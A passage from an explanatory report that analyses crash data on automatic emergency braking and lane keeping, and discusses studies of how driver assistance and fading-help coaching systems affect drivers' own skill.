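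Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 9.1 times per 100 million miles, compared with 22.0 times for cars without it. After adjustment for model year, state and a few other factors, the reduction was 50% (47 to 53). Quasi-induced exposure gave 48% (44 to 51) for the same cars with the same adjustments. For lane systems, the mileage-based estimate was 13% (−25 to 40) and quasi-induced exposure gave 15%, but the mileage-based range is so wide that the similar estimates are little evidence that the methods agree.

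Quasi-induced exposure assumes that cars with and without AEB are hit from behind equally often per mile. The mileage data showed that cars with AEB were hit 6% less often (interval 1% to 10%), which counts against the worry that AEB gets cars rear-ended by braking too sharply. It also means the standard method slightly underestimates AEB's benefit. With 6% fewer control crashes among equipped cars, an estimated benefit of 48% should be about 51%. However, a second analysis that treated each vehicle separately gave an interval of −3% to 14% for the reduction in being hit from behind, so the difference may be due to chance.

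An error of that size would affect the lane results far more. If cars with lane keeping were also hit from behind 6% less often per mile, the 5.3% reduction would become 11%, and if they were hit 6% more often, there would be no reduction.

Agreement between the two methods supports using rear-struck crashes as a measure of miles driven, but it does not show that equipped and unequipped cars have similar drivers. Both methods use the same crashes and cars, and PARTS could not link mileage to the driver's age or sex. If owners of equipped cars were more careful drivers, AEB would look better under either method.

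### Where equipped cars still crash

In its 2026 report, PARTS looked for conditions in which AEB and lane systems may work less well. It compared the share of crashed cars that had a system under different conditions, looking for unusually high shares. PARTS did not estimate effectiveness, and it warns that a high share could have other causes.

Cars with AEB were overrepresented in front-to-rear crashes on curves, on snow and ice, and among older drivers. That does not mean that AEB makes matters worse there. Working out the unadjusted reduction separately for each condition gives:

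| Condition | Unadjusted reduction with AEB |
|---|---|
| Straight road | 58% |
| Curve | 43% |
| Dry surface | 58% |
| Snow or slush | 25% |
| Ice or frost | 22% |
| Driver aged 14 to 24 | 59% |
| Driver aged 75 or over | 43% |

Equipped cars still do better in every row, but on snow and ice the margin is small. If adjustment reduced these figures in the same proportion as the overall figure, AEB would prevent only about a fifth of crashes on snow or ice. This is physically plausible, since a car on ice needs far more distance to stop and AEB often starts braking late.

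The age pattern matches an earlier, adjusted PARTS estimate that AEB prevented 52.3% of relevant crashes for drivers under 25 and 35.3% for those aged 75 and over. PARTS suggests that older drivers may more often meet situations that AEB handles badly, such as another car cutting in, but calls this speculative.

Cars with pedestrian AEB were overrepresented in crashes with pedestrians aged 15 to 19. Teenagers may step out more suddenly, which would give the sensors less time. This finding is weaker than the others because it has no control group, since a crash in which the car is hit from behind involves no pedestrian whose age could be compared.

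### Fatal crashes

PARTS's data from 16 states included too few deaths to analyse fatal crashes separately. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* page lists a later PARTS report on lane keeping that uses the national register of fatal crashes. Scharber (2024), in *Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes*, had already used that register for NHTSA and estimated that lane keeping reduces fatal road departures by 24%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 42%.

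The estimate is higher than PARTS's partly because Scharber counted only crashes that lane keeping might have prevented. She left out crashes in which the driver had lost control or swerved to avoid something, and crashes on roads that had speed limits below 40 mph or were covered in snow or ice. PARTS counted many of these crashes, which makes a system that cannot help in them look less effective.

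Scharber's sample was small, at 3,509 vehicles, because the register does not list optional equipment, so she could use only models on which lane keeping was either standard or unavailable. Cars with lane keeping also tended to have AEB, which might make a crash survivable by slowing the car before it hits a tree. Using cars without lane keeping, she estimated the effect of AEB alone on fatal road departures at about 4%, but the interval was too wide to rule out a large effect.

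Her control group may also have been unbalanced. Women drove 51.6% of the rear-struck cars with lane keeping and 42.1% of those without. Researchers in New Zealand found that women were hit from behind more often per kilometre driven. If that is also true in the United States, the control crashes overstate how far the equipped cars travelled, which makes lane keeping look more effective than it is. But more of the equipped cars had blind spot warning, which might help drivers avoid being hit from behind and so make lane keeping look less effective than it is.

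### Partial automation

Lane centring is the steering half of partial automation (Level 2). Adding it to lane keeping made no visible difference in the PARTS data, where the estimated effect on all crashes was 4.4% with lane centring and 5.3% without it. The only lane package with a significant effect on fatal and serious crashes did include lane centring, but the interval for that effect starts just above zero.

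These crash records are weak evidence for or against partial automation. Only some of the cars with lane centring had it as part of a full Level 2 system, and the records don't show whether lane centring, which can prevent a crash only when it is on, was in use at the time.

Counting crashes only while the system is on would make even a useless system seem safe, because people tend to use partial automation on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. A fair test would compare miles driven with the system on against miles driven in similar cars, on similar roads, with ordinary crash avoidance but no partial automation. PARTS recommends collecting mileage with assistance features available and engaged, which would provide half of that comparison.

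Insurance claims avoid the gaps in police reporting, but they are less specific about the crash. PARTS cites findings by the Highway Loss Data Institute, the insurance industry's research body, that some assistance features reduced claims for injuries to other people by up to 24%. We would expect this to be lower than the figure for AEB in police records even if both are right, because claims include many crashes that a given feature was never meant to prevent.

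### Equipment that drivers switch off

All these studies measure the effect of having a system, including for owners who turn it off. That measure suits a regulator deciding whether to require the equipment, but an engineer who wants to know how well the system works when it is on needs a different figure.

Use of lane keeping varies a good deal. Scharber cites a 2016 survey of cars brought to 14 dealerships around Washington, which found lane keeping on in 55% of 358 cars. Among the makes she lists, the share ranged from 72% for Chevrolet to 87% for Volvo, so some others must have been far lower. Cars with higher mileage were less likely to have it on, perhaps because their drivers had had more time to become annoyed by it.

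If drivers who leave a system on have the same risk as those who switch it off, the effect of using it is the measured effect divided by the share who use it:

$$\frac{5.3\%}{0.55} \approx 9.6\%$$

AEB was on in 93% of cars in the 2023 observations that Mueller cites, so the same calculation gives 49.1% ÷ 0.93, or about 53%. The assumption is doubtful, because people who turn lane keeping off may be those who drift least or those who drive most aggressively. A system can also be switched on but inactive, for example because the car is going too slowly.

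### Why braking helps more than lane keeping

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents about half of the crashes it targets, and lane keeping about one in twenty. Drivers' intent may explain the difference. Hardly anyone means to hit the car ahead, but drivers often cross lane markings on purpose, so a lane system has to intervene gently in case the driver means to cross.

Pedestrian AEB does not fit this explanation well. Drivers want to avoid pedestrians even more than they want to avoid cars, yet the estimated reduction is only 8.5%, close to that for lane keeping, so clear intent is evidently not enough. A pedestrian is smaller than a car and can step out from behind a parked van, which leaves the system little time to act.

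The warnings fit the explanation better. Forward collision warning alone reduced relevant crashes by 16%, and lane departure warning alone by about 2%. Neither system steers or brakes, so weak steering can't account for the difference. A driver who often crosses lane markings on purpose may learn to ignore the lane warning, while collision warnings are more often useful. But many drivers turn the lane warning off, and some drivers who leave the road are asleep or drunk and may not respond to any sound. In Scharber's data, about 40% of drivers in fatal road departures had been drinking, compared with 3% of those in control crashes.

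There are at least four other possible reasons why lane keeping does less than AEB.

Correcting for drivers who switch lane keeping off raises the lane keeping estimate from 5.3% to about 9.6%, as calculated above. Switching off could explain the whole gap only if just one driver in ten left the system on.

Road-departure crashes have different causes, and lane keeping is meant for those that begin with a car drifting. *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data*, which draws on 36 million miles of recorded driving, found that loss of control preceded 22% of road-departure crashes. A small steering correction won't recover a car that is already sliding. Many systems also don't work at low speed. Scharber gives an average minimum of 36 mph, and about 24% of fatal road departures in 2022 happened where the speed limit was below 40 mph.

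These corrections can be combined. If 55% of drivers have lane keeping on, 78% of crashes don't begin with loss of control, and 76% happen on fast enough roads, then lane keeping has a chance to act in about a third of road departures:

$$0.55 \times 0.78 \times 0.76 \approx 0.33, \qquad \frac{5.3\%}{0.33} \approx 16\%$$

The shares come from different groups of crashes and may overlap, so this comparison is only a rough guide. But a large gap remains even though the comparison favors lane keeping, since it makes no similar allowance for crashes AEB could not have prevented.

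Lane keeping relies on a camera to detect lane markings, so worn paint, snow or a missing edge line should make it less effective. Police data contain little information about paint, and PARTS did not study its condition. The indirect evidence does not suggest that markings are the main problem. Cars with lane systems were overrepresented in road departures on roads with three lanes or with five or more, which are often major roads of the kind these systems are designed for. Scharber's estimate rose from 24% to 26% when she included roads covered in snow, ice and the like, although this added only 43 vehicles.

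**Weak steering.** *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) lists steering actuator limits among the reasons lane keeping fails. In *Categorizing Road Departure Residual Crashes for a Simulated Lane-Keep-Assist (LKA) System*, Galloway, Sherony and colleagues examined the crashes that a simulated system did not prevent. In some, the car left the road at a steep angle or hit an object very close to where it left. In others, the car missed the object but couldn't get back onto the road. Stronger or earlier steering might have helped in some of these cases, but crash records can't test this because they don't show how hard the system steered.

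Weak steering and switched-off systems are both related to the problem of intent. Carmakers limit the steering torque so that a driver who means to cross the line can still do so, and drivers switch lane keeping off when it resists manoeuvres they intended. A system that inferred intent better could steer harder when the driver was drifting and not intervene otherwise, and more people would probably leave it on. Unclear intent could therefore be responsible for much of the gap, even if the immediate causes were weak torque and drivers switching the system off.

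The present data can't show how much. According to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), future PARTS studies will try to establish whether a feature was on or activated at the time of the crash. It would also help to know whether the system steered, how hard, and whether the driver steered against it. If drivers often resisted a correction just before leaving the road, that would suggest a conflict over intent or a startled driver. If most cars left the road while the system was steering at its limit and the driver did nothing, stronger steering would be a more promising remedy.

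Cars that track the driver's eyes make another test possible. Euro NCAP now rewards lane systems that intervene less when an attentive driver crosses a line on purpose. If a carmaker adds this feature to an existing model without changing the maximum torque, researchers can compare road departures before and after the change, along with the share of owners who keep the system on. An improvement would be much more direct evidence that intent matters than the difference between AEB and lane keeping, because those systems differ in too many other ways.

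## Checking what assistance does to the driver's own skill

Crash records from equipped cars cover people driving with the help they are used to, so they contain little information about how the same people would drive a hire car without it. A system can prevent crashes while its drivers get worse at the task it assists with, or never learn it properly, and results collected with the system on may still look excellent. Researchers can check for this by measuring the same drivers with the system turned off.

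### How help can hide a worse driver

Suppose a novice turns into a bend too late and the assistant adds the missing steering. The car comes out cleanly, so the driver concludes that the timing was right and turns in late again on the next lap. *Proximal State Nudging* describes this as misattribution, in which drivers credit their own faulty input for a result the assistant produced. The risk is probably greatest when software adds the correction without moving the steering wheel, because the driver cannot feel it.

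The US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) sets out a theory of why such mistakes persist. Drivers constantly compare the result of an action with the result they expected. If it is worse, they correct the action, and if it is better, they may put in less effort. When a system compensates for a mistake, the result is better than the driver's action alone would have produced, so the driver keeps making the mistake or gets more careless. This learning is not conscious, so warning drivers about it may not help much.

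Assisted drivers also practise less. The same report cites Bainbridge's "irony of automation", in which people find a task harder the less often they do it but still have to take over when the automation fails.

Over-reliance is different from lost skill, although both can lead to the same crash. A driver who trusts the blind spot light may stop looking over their shoulder but still know how to. Risk-taking is distinct from both, and a driver who takes more risks with assistance may be as skilled as before. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) reports interviews with Australian drivers, one of whom normally drove 10 km/h below the speed limit but set adaptive cruise control to the limit.

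### Measuring drivers with the system off

The basic test measures people driving alone, lets them practise with assistance, and then measures them alone again. A comparison group spends the same time practising without help. The effect of assistance on learning is

$$(\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{assisted}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{alone}}$$

If assisted drivers improve by 5 points and unassisted drivers by 20, the assistance has slowed learning but hasn't reduced the assisted group's skill. To detect a loss of skill, researchers have to start with people who can already do the task.

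*Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) shows how misleading assisted scores can be. The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to three groups. Everyone steered a simulated race car while software controlled its speed. They did eight runs without steering help, 25 training runs and, after a ten-minute break, eight more runs without help. One group trained without assistance. Another trained with full assistance, in which the motor cancelled the driver's steering torque. The third trained with assistance that faded over the training runs. The score, out of 100, combined the share of the lap completed, the lap time and how far the car strayed off the track.

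| Training | Before, alone | Late in training | After, alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5 | about 70 | 68.0 | 24.6 |
| Full help | 39.2 | about 95 | 63.4 | 24.2 |
| Fading help | 49.6 | about 85 | 86.8 | 37.2 |

The drivers with full help had the best scores in training and the worst afterwards, so anyone judging by the training scores would have chosen the wrong method. They still improved about as much as the people who taught themselves, perhaps because the unassisted test runs were practice too, and because they could feel the wheel following a good line.

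Drivers trained with fading help did better than both other groups. They completed every lap in the final test and averaged 108.8 seconds, compared with 112.2 for the self-taught group and 111.9 for the full-help group. Their final score was 19 points higher than the self-taught group's, but this somewhat overstates the benefit because they were already 6 points ahead before training. Although that initial difference was not statistically significant, comparing how much each group improved is still fairer, and it leaves an advantage of about 13 points.

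#### How the help faded

Assistance started at 100 on a scale from 0 to 100. After each run with score $S$, the system calculated a change in the level:

$$\Delta L = \begin{cases} 0.8\,(90 - S), \text{ up to } +25 & \text{if } S < 90 \\ 1.5\,(90 - S), \text{ down to } -15 & \text{if } S \ge 90 \end{cases}$$

A driver who scored 95 would lose 7.5 points of assistance, and one who scored 85 would gain 4. The system then mixed the new level with a planned curve and kept the result within limits that fell over time. After run 12 the next level had to be between 35 and about 71, and after run 20 it could be no higher than about 13. The last two runs had no assistance.

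The group averaged about 85 during training, below the pass mark of 90, so the performance rule alone would often have increased the help. Much of the fading must therefore have come from the schedule. The study is good evidence for withdrawing help gradually, but it doesn't show that adjusting the help to each driver adds anything. Adding a group in which everyone followed the same schedule would test that. The fading group also received advice at each stage about how much to steer for themselves, which may have contributed to the result.

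### Reducing help where the driver can learn

The racing coach changes its help only between runs. Proximal State Nudging (PSN), which researchers at Stanford, UCLA and Toyota Research Institute published in May 2026, can change its help from one part of a bend to the next. It also guides drivers towards situations where they have something to learn. The name comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the gap between what a learner can do alone and with help.

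*Proximal State Nudging* estimates this gap for each state $s$ of the car, such as its position and speed:

$$\text{gap}(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, \text{with help}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, \text{alone}]$$

$R$ is the task reward from that state onwards. One model learns to predict it from assisted drives and another from unassisted drives. The method rescales the difference between their predictions to a *learnability* $\phi(s)$ between 0 and 1. If the driver already copes alone, or fails even with help, the difference and the learnability are both small.

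The expert program's share of control, $\alpha$, then falls as learnability rises:

$$\alpha' = \alpha\,(1 - \phi(s))$$

If the expert's normal share is 0.8 and the learnability is 0.75, the expert's share falls to 0.2. The person at the wheel then does most of the driving and can tell which results are their own.

To decide where to guide the driver, the planner scores several short routes, giving equal weight to average learnability and task reward. Suppose the ideal racing line has a learnability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.9, and a slightly wider line has 0.7 and 0.6. The ideal line scores 0.55 and the wider line scores 0.65, so the assistant guides the driver along the wider one, where the driver can learn more about recovering.

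The gap is an imperfect guide to learning because it measures how much the help improves the result. A strong expert program can take a complete beginner through a bend that is far too hard for them. Because the gap there is large, the method treats the bend as a good place to learn and reduces the help, but the beginner may just crash. The method therefore gives the least help in the places where it would improve the result most. This makes collisions during practice as important a result as the improvement afterwards.

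#### The racing and parking studies

The researchers ran two studies in the CARLA simulator, each with 30 people split evenly between PSN, plain blending and practising alone. Most participants were university students. In plain blending, the expert program had a fixed 80% share of control.

The racers drove two laps alone, two practice laps under their group's condition and two more alone, and were told to finish each lap as quickly as possible. The researchers had estimated learnability beforehand from 50 drives by novices, with and without help. Learnability was highest around a tight turn late in the lap and depended on speed. PSN would guide a slower driver to take this turn wide, and a faster one to concentrate on the stretch after the *apex*, the innermost point of the turn.

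In the other study, people parallel parked in a 13-metre gap between two stationary vehicles. They made two attempts alone, then four practice attempts, then four more alone, two from a familiar starting angle and two from a new one. Here PSN guided each driver to the starting point with the highest learnability, as estimated from attempts by 17 other novices.

| Measure | PSN compared with blending | PSN compared with practising alone |
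|---|---|---|
| Racing: improvement in lap time | About 5 times as large | Smaller |
| Racing: improvement in similarity to an expert's drive | Larger, not significant | Larger |
| Racing: improvement in smoothness of the controls | Larger, not significant | Larger |
| Racing: collisions during practice | Both low | Less than half as many |
| Parking: improvement from the new angle | Over 7 times as large | Larger |
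| Parking: collisions during practice | More | Less than 60% as many |

PSN drivers also improved more than the other groups from the familiar parking angle, but the evidence was weaker. The result from the new angle is more interesting because it suggests drivers had learned something about parking rather than just memorising one manoeuvre. Several PSN drivers described working out where to turn the wheel, whereas people who practised alone mainly mentioned getting used to its sensitivity.

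Practising alone improved lap times significantly more than PSN did. The researchers suggest that drivers who practised alone fixated on lap time and neglected smooth control, but all the drivers had been told to improve their lap times. For someone who wants to get faster in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, practising alone was the better choice. Measuring similarity to an expert also favours PSN, since its routes came from expert drives.

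In parking, blending made practice safer than PSN did. One would expect this trade-off, because a driver with more control can make more mistakes and learn more from them.

The fivefold and sevenfold figures are less impressive than they sound. If the blending group's lap times hardly changed, even a modest improvement would be many times larger. Giving the expert an 80% share also makes blending a weak baseline for teaching. In their own tests with simulated students, the researchers set the share at 10% because higher shares didn't help during assistance and made the students worse on their own. A smaller share might have closed much of the gap.

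PSN differs from blending in both where it guides the driver and how much it helps, so the studies can't show which difference mattered. The human studies kept the learnability estimates fixed for the whole hour, so updating them as a person improves remains untested outside simulation. With only ten people per group, the non-significant results are weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

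### After ten minutes with a safety filter

A safety filter is not designed to teach, but it can still affect what people learn. The third, unassisted session of the 83-person study by Oh and colleagues gives some evidence of this.

The unassisted group's average lap time fell with each session. Both filter groups were fastest in the second session, when they had help, and slowed in the third, finishing slightly behind the unassisted group. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers describe the pattern in their appendix as a tendency towards over-reliance, and they list it among the limitations of their filter.

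Even if the filter had simply been useful, drivers would slow down when it was switched off, so slowing down does not by itself show over-reliance. The comparison with the unassisted group is more informative, because it suggests that the filter groups learned less from the same time on the track. But ten minutes is a short time to form a habit, and lap time is an odd measure for a filter designed to prevent accidents. If drivers had come to depend on the filter to catch late braking, the clearest sign would be that they left the track more often in the third session than the unassisted group did.

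Oh and colleagues suggest adding cues that coach the driver before the filter needs to act. The driver would then make the correction, and the filter would step in only if the driver didn't.

### Months and years of ordinary driving

The racing and parking experiments lasted about an hour or a little more and mostly involved young people learning something new. They can show that one kind of help teaches better than another on the day. The racing coach's final test came ten minutes after training, and the PSN researchers say that longer studies should test retention. Neither experiment could show whether years of using parking sensors weaken an experienced driver's ability to park without them.

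The best evidence on how assistance affects drivers' own skill comes from interviews. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios spoke to 60 drivers who had owned their current cars for 2.3 years on average. Several said they now struggled to park without sensors or a camera. One nearly reversed into a pole in her son's car because she forgot it had no sensors. Another, driving a car without a blind spot signal, assumed that the lack of a signal meant the lane was clear. Some effects were positive, such as keeping a longer gap to avoid setting off the collision warning. The drivers were describing their own driving, or sometimes a spouse's, and nobody tested how well they parked before or after they started using assistance. The sensor and blind spot stories also sound more like over-reliance than lost skill.

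*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* is based on interviews with 103 Tesla drivers. The reported long-term effects included over-reliance and loss of skill, but also a better ability to take over from FSD Beta, perhaps because it gave drivers more practice at doing so.

*Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems* (Miller, 2018) came closer to a proper test. In a simulator, 30 people drove for about 40 minutes by hand, 80 minutes with lane keeping and another 40 by hand, spread over three days within a week. A control group of 18 drove by hand throughout. Miller concluded that drivers had begun to rely on the system and did worse when it was removed. Those who trusted it most deteriorated most, but they also had riskier habits to begin with, so trust may not have been the cause. Participants did distracting tasks on a screen in most of the drives,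 so the study is better evidence about divided attention than about steering ability.

The Federal Highway Administration's experiment was more reassuring. It assigned 48 people to drive four simulator sessions with lane keeping, a form of adaptive cruise control, both or neither. Drivers with help looked at the road more, and getting used to the systems did not impair their responses to emergencies. But people were tested only in their assigned condition, so the experiment provides little evidence of how they would cope after losing the help. According to the report, earlier studies often tested people who were new to the technology. Some of the harm in those studies may have come from not knowing the system's limits, a problem that should lessen with experience. Short experiments can therefore overstate the long-term harm as well as miss it.

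Field studies have followed drivers for longer, but they mostly measured attention. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports on 29 people over four weeks. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or to take both hands off the wheel with partial automation than without it, although the pattern differed between groups. *Trust but Verify*, from the American motoring organisation AAA, describes a study of 30 drivers whose attention also tended to drop after weeks of use. They sensibly used the systems more when the road was less demanding.

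National records cover far more cars but in less detail. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, matched a year of Israeli speeding tickets to 2.6 million cars. Models with lane, distance or pedestrian warnings had about 11% to 14% more tickets after adjustment for mileage, the number of cars and the type of car. The association appeared only among drivers prone to violations, a tendency the study estimated from parking tickets. The data describe car models, not individuals before and after they bought a warning system, so the association may arise because people who like to drive fast choose models that have one.

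A direct test of skill loss would not be difficult to design. Researchers could have new owners park and reverse on a closed course with the aids off, test them again a year or two later, and compare them with people who bought similar cars without the aids. The study should include experienced drivers, because only they have much skill to lose. Giving everyone a few minutes to readjust before the later test would help distinguish lost skill from a habit of waiting for a warning beep.

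### When lost skill matters

A driver's own skill matters most when the driver is trying to learn. A racing student or learner driver who drives well only with an assistant has not learned what the lessons were meant to teach. One of the interviewed Australians thought new drivers should learn without assistance for this reason.

Drivers' own skill also matters when the assistance can become unavailable. Snow can cover a camera, a system may not work on a particular road, and people borrow cars that may lack it. Drivers who must take over from a failing system need the skill at a difficult moment, with no time to practice first.

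If the help is reliable and nearly always available, losing the corresponding skill may do little harm. With anti-lock brakes, for example, drivers largely no longer need to pump the pedal on a slippery road. But Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite evidence that drivers with anti-lock brakes followed other cars more closely, so risk-taking can offset some of the benefit of even a dependable system.

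A rough calculation shows how much the availability of help matters. Suppose that a system prevents a share $b$ of some type of crash when it is present, and that drivers who have grown used to it have a share $s$ more of these crashes when it is absent. If they drive a fraction $f$ of their miles without it, they are still better off overall when

$$f < \frac{b}{b+s}$$

For emergency braking, $b$ is about 0.5. If dependence on it raised drivers' risk without it by half, they would still be safer overall as long as they had it for more than half of their miles. For lane keeping, $b$ is only about 0.05, so the same increase in risk would cancel the benefit once drivers did 9% of their miles without it. The 50% increase is hypothetical, since nobody has measured the real one, but it clearly takes a much smaller side effect to cancel the benefit of a weak system than that of a strong one.

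The benefit $b$ comes from crash records of equipped cars, so it already reflects any careless driving that the system encourages while it is present. Subtracting over-reliance from $b$ would count the same harm twice. Researchers still need to measure $s$, which they can do only with the system off.

Deliberately reducing help so that drivers learn makes sense in a simulator or on a closed track. On a public road, a car should not reduce emergency braking to teach the driver, because that could cause a crash. Lane keeping offers more opportunity for teaching, because many drifts are harmless. The car could still keep the driver on the road and report afterwards how often it had to steer them back.
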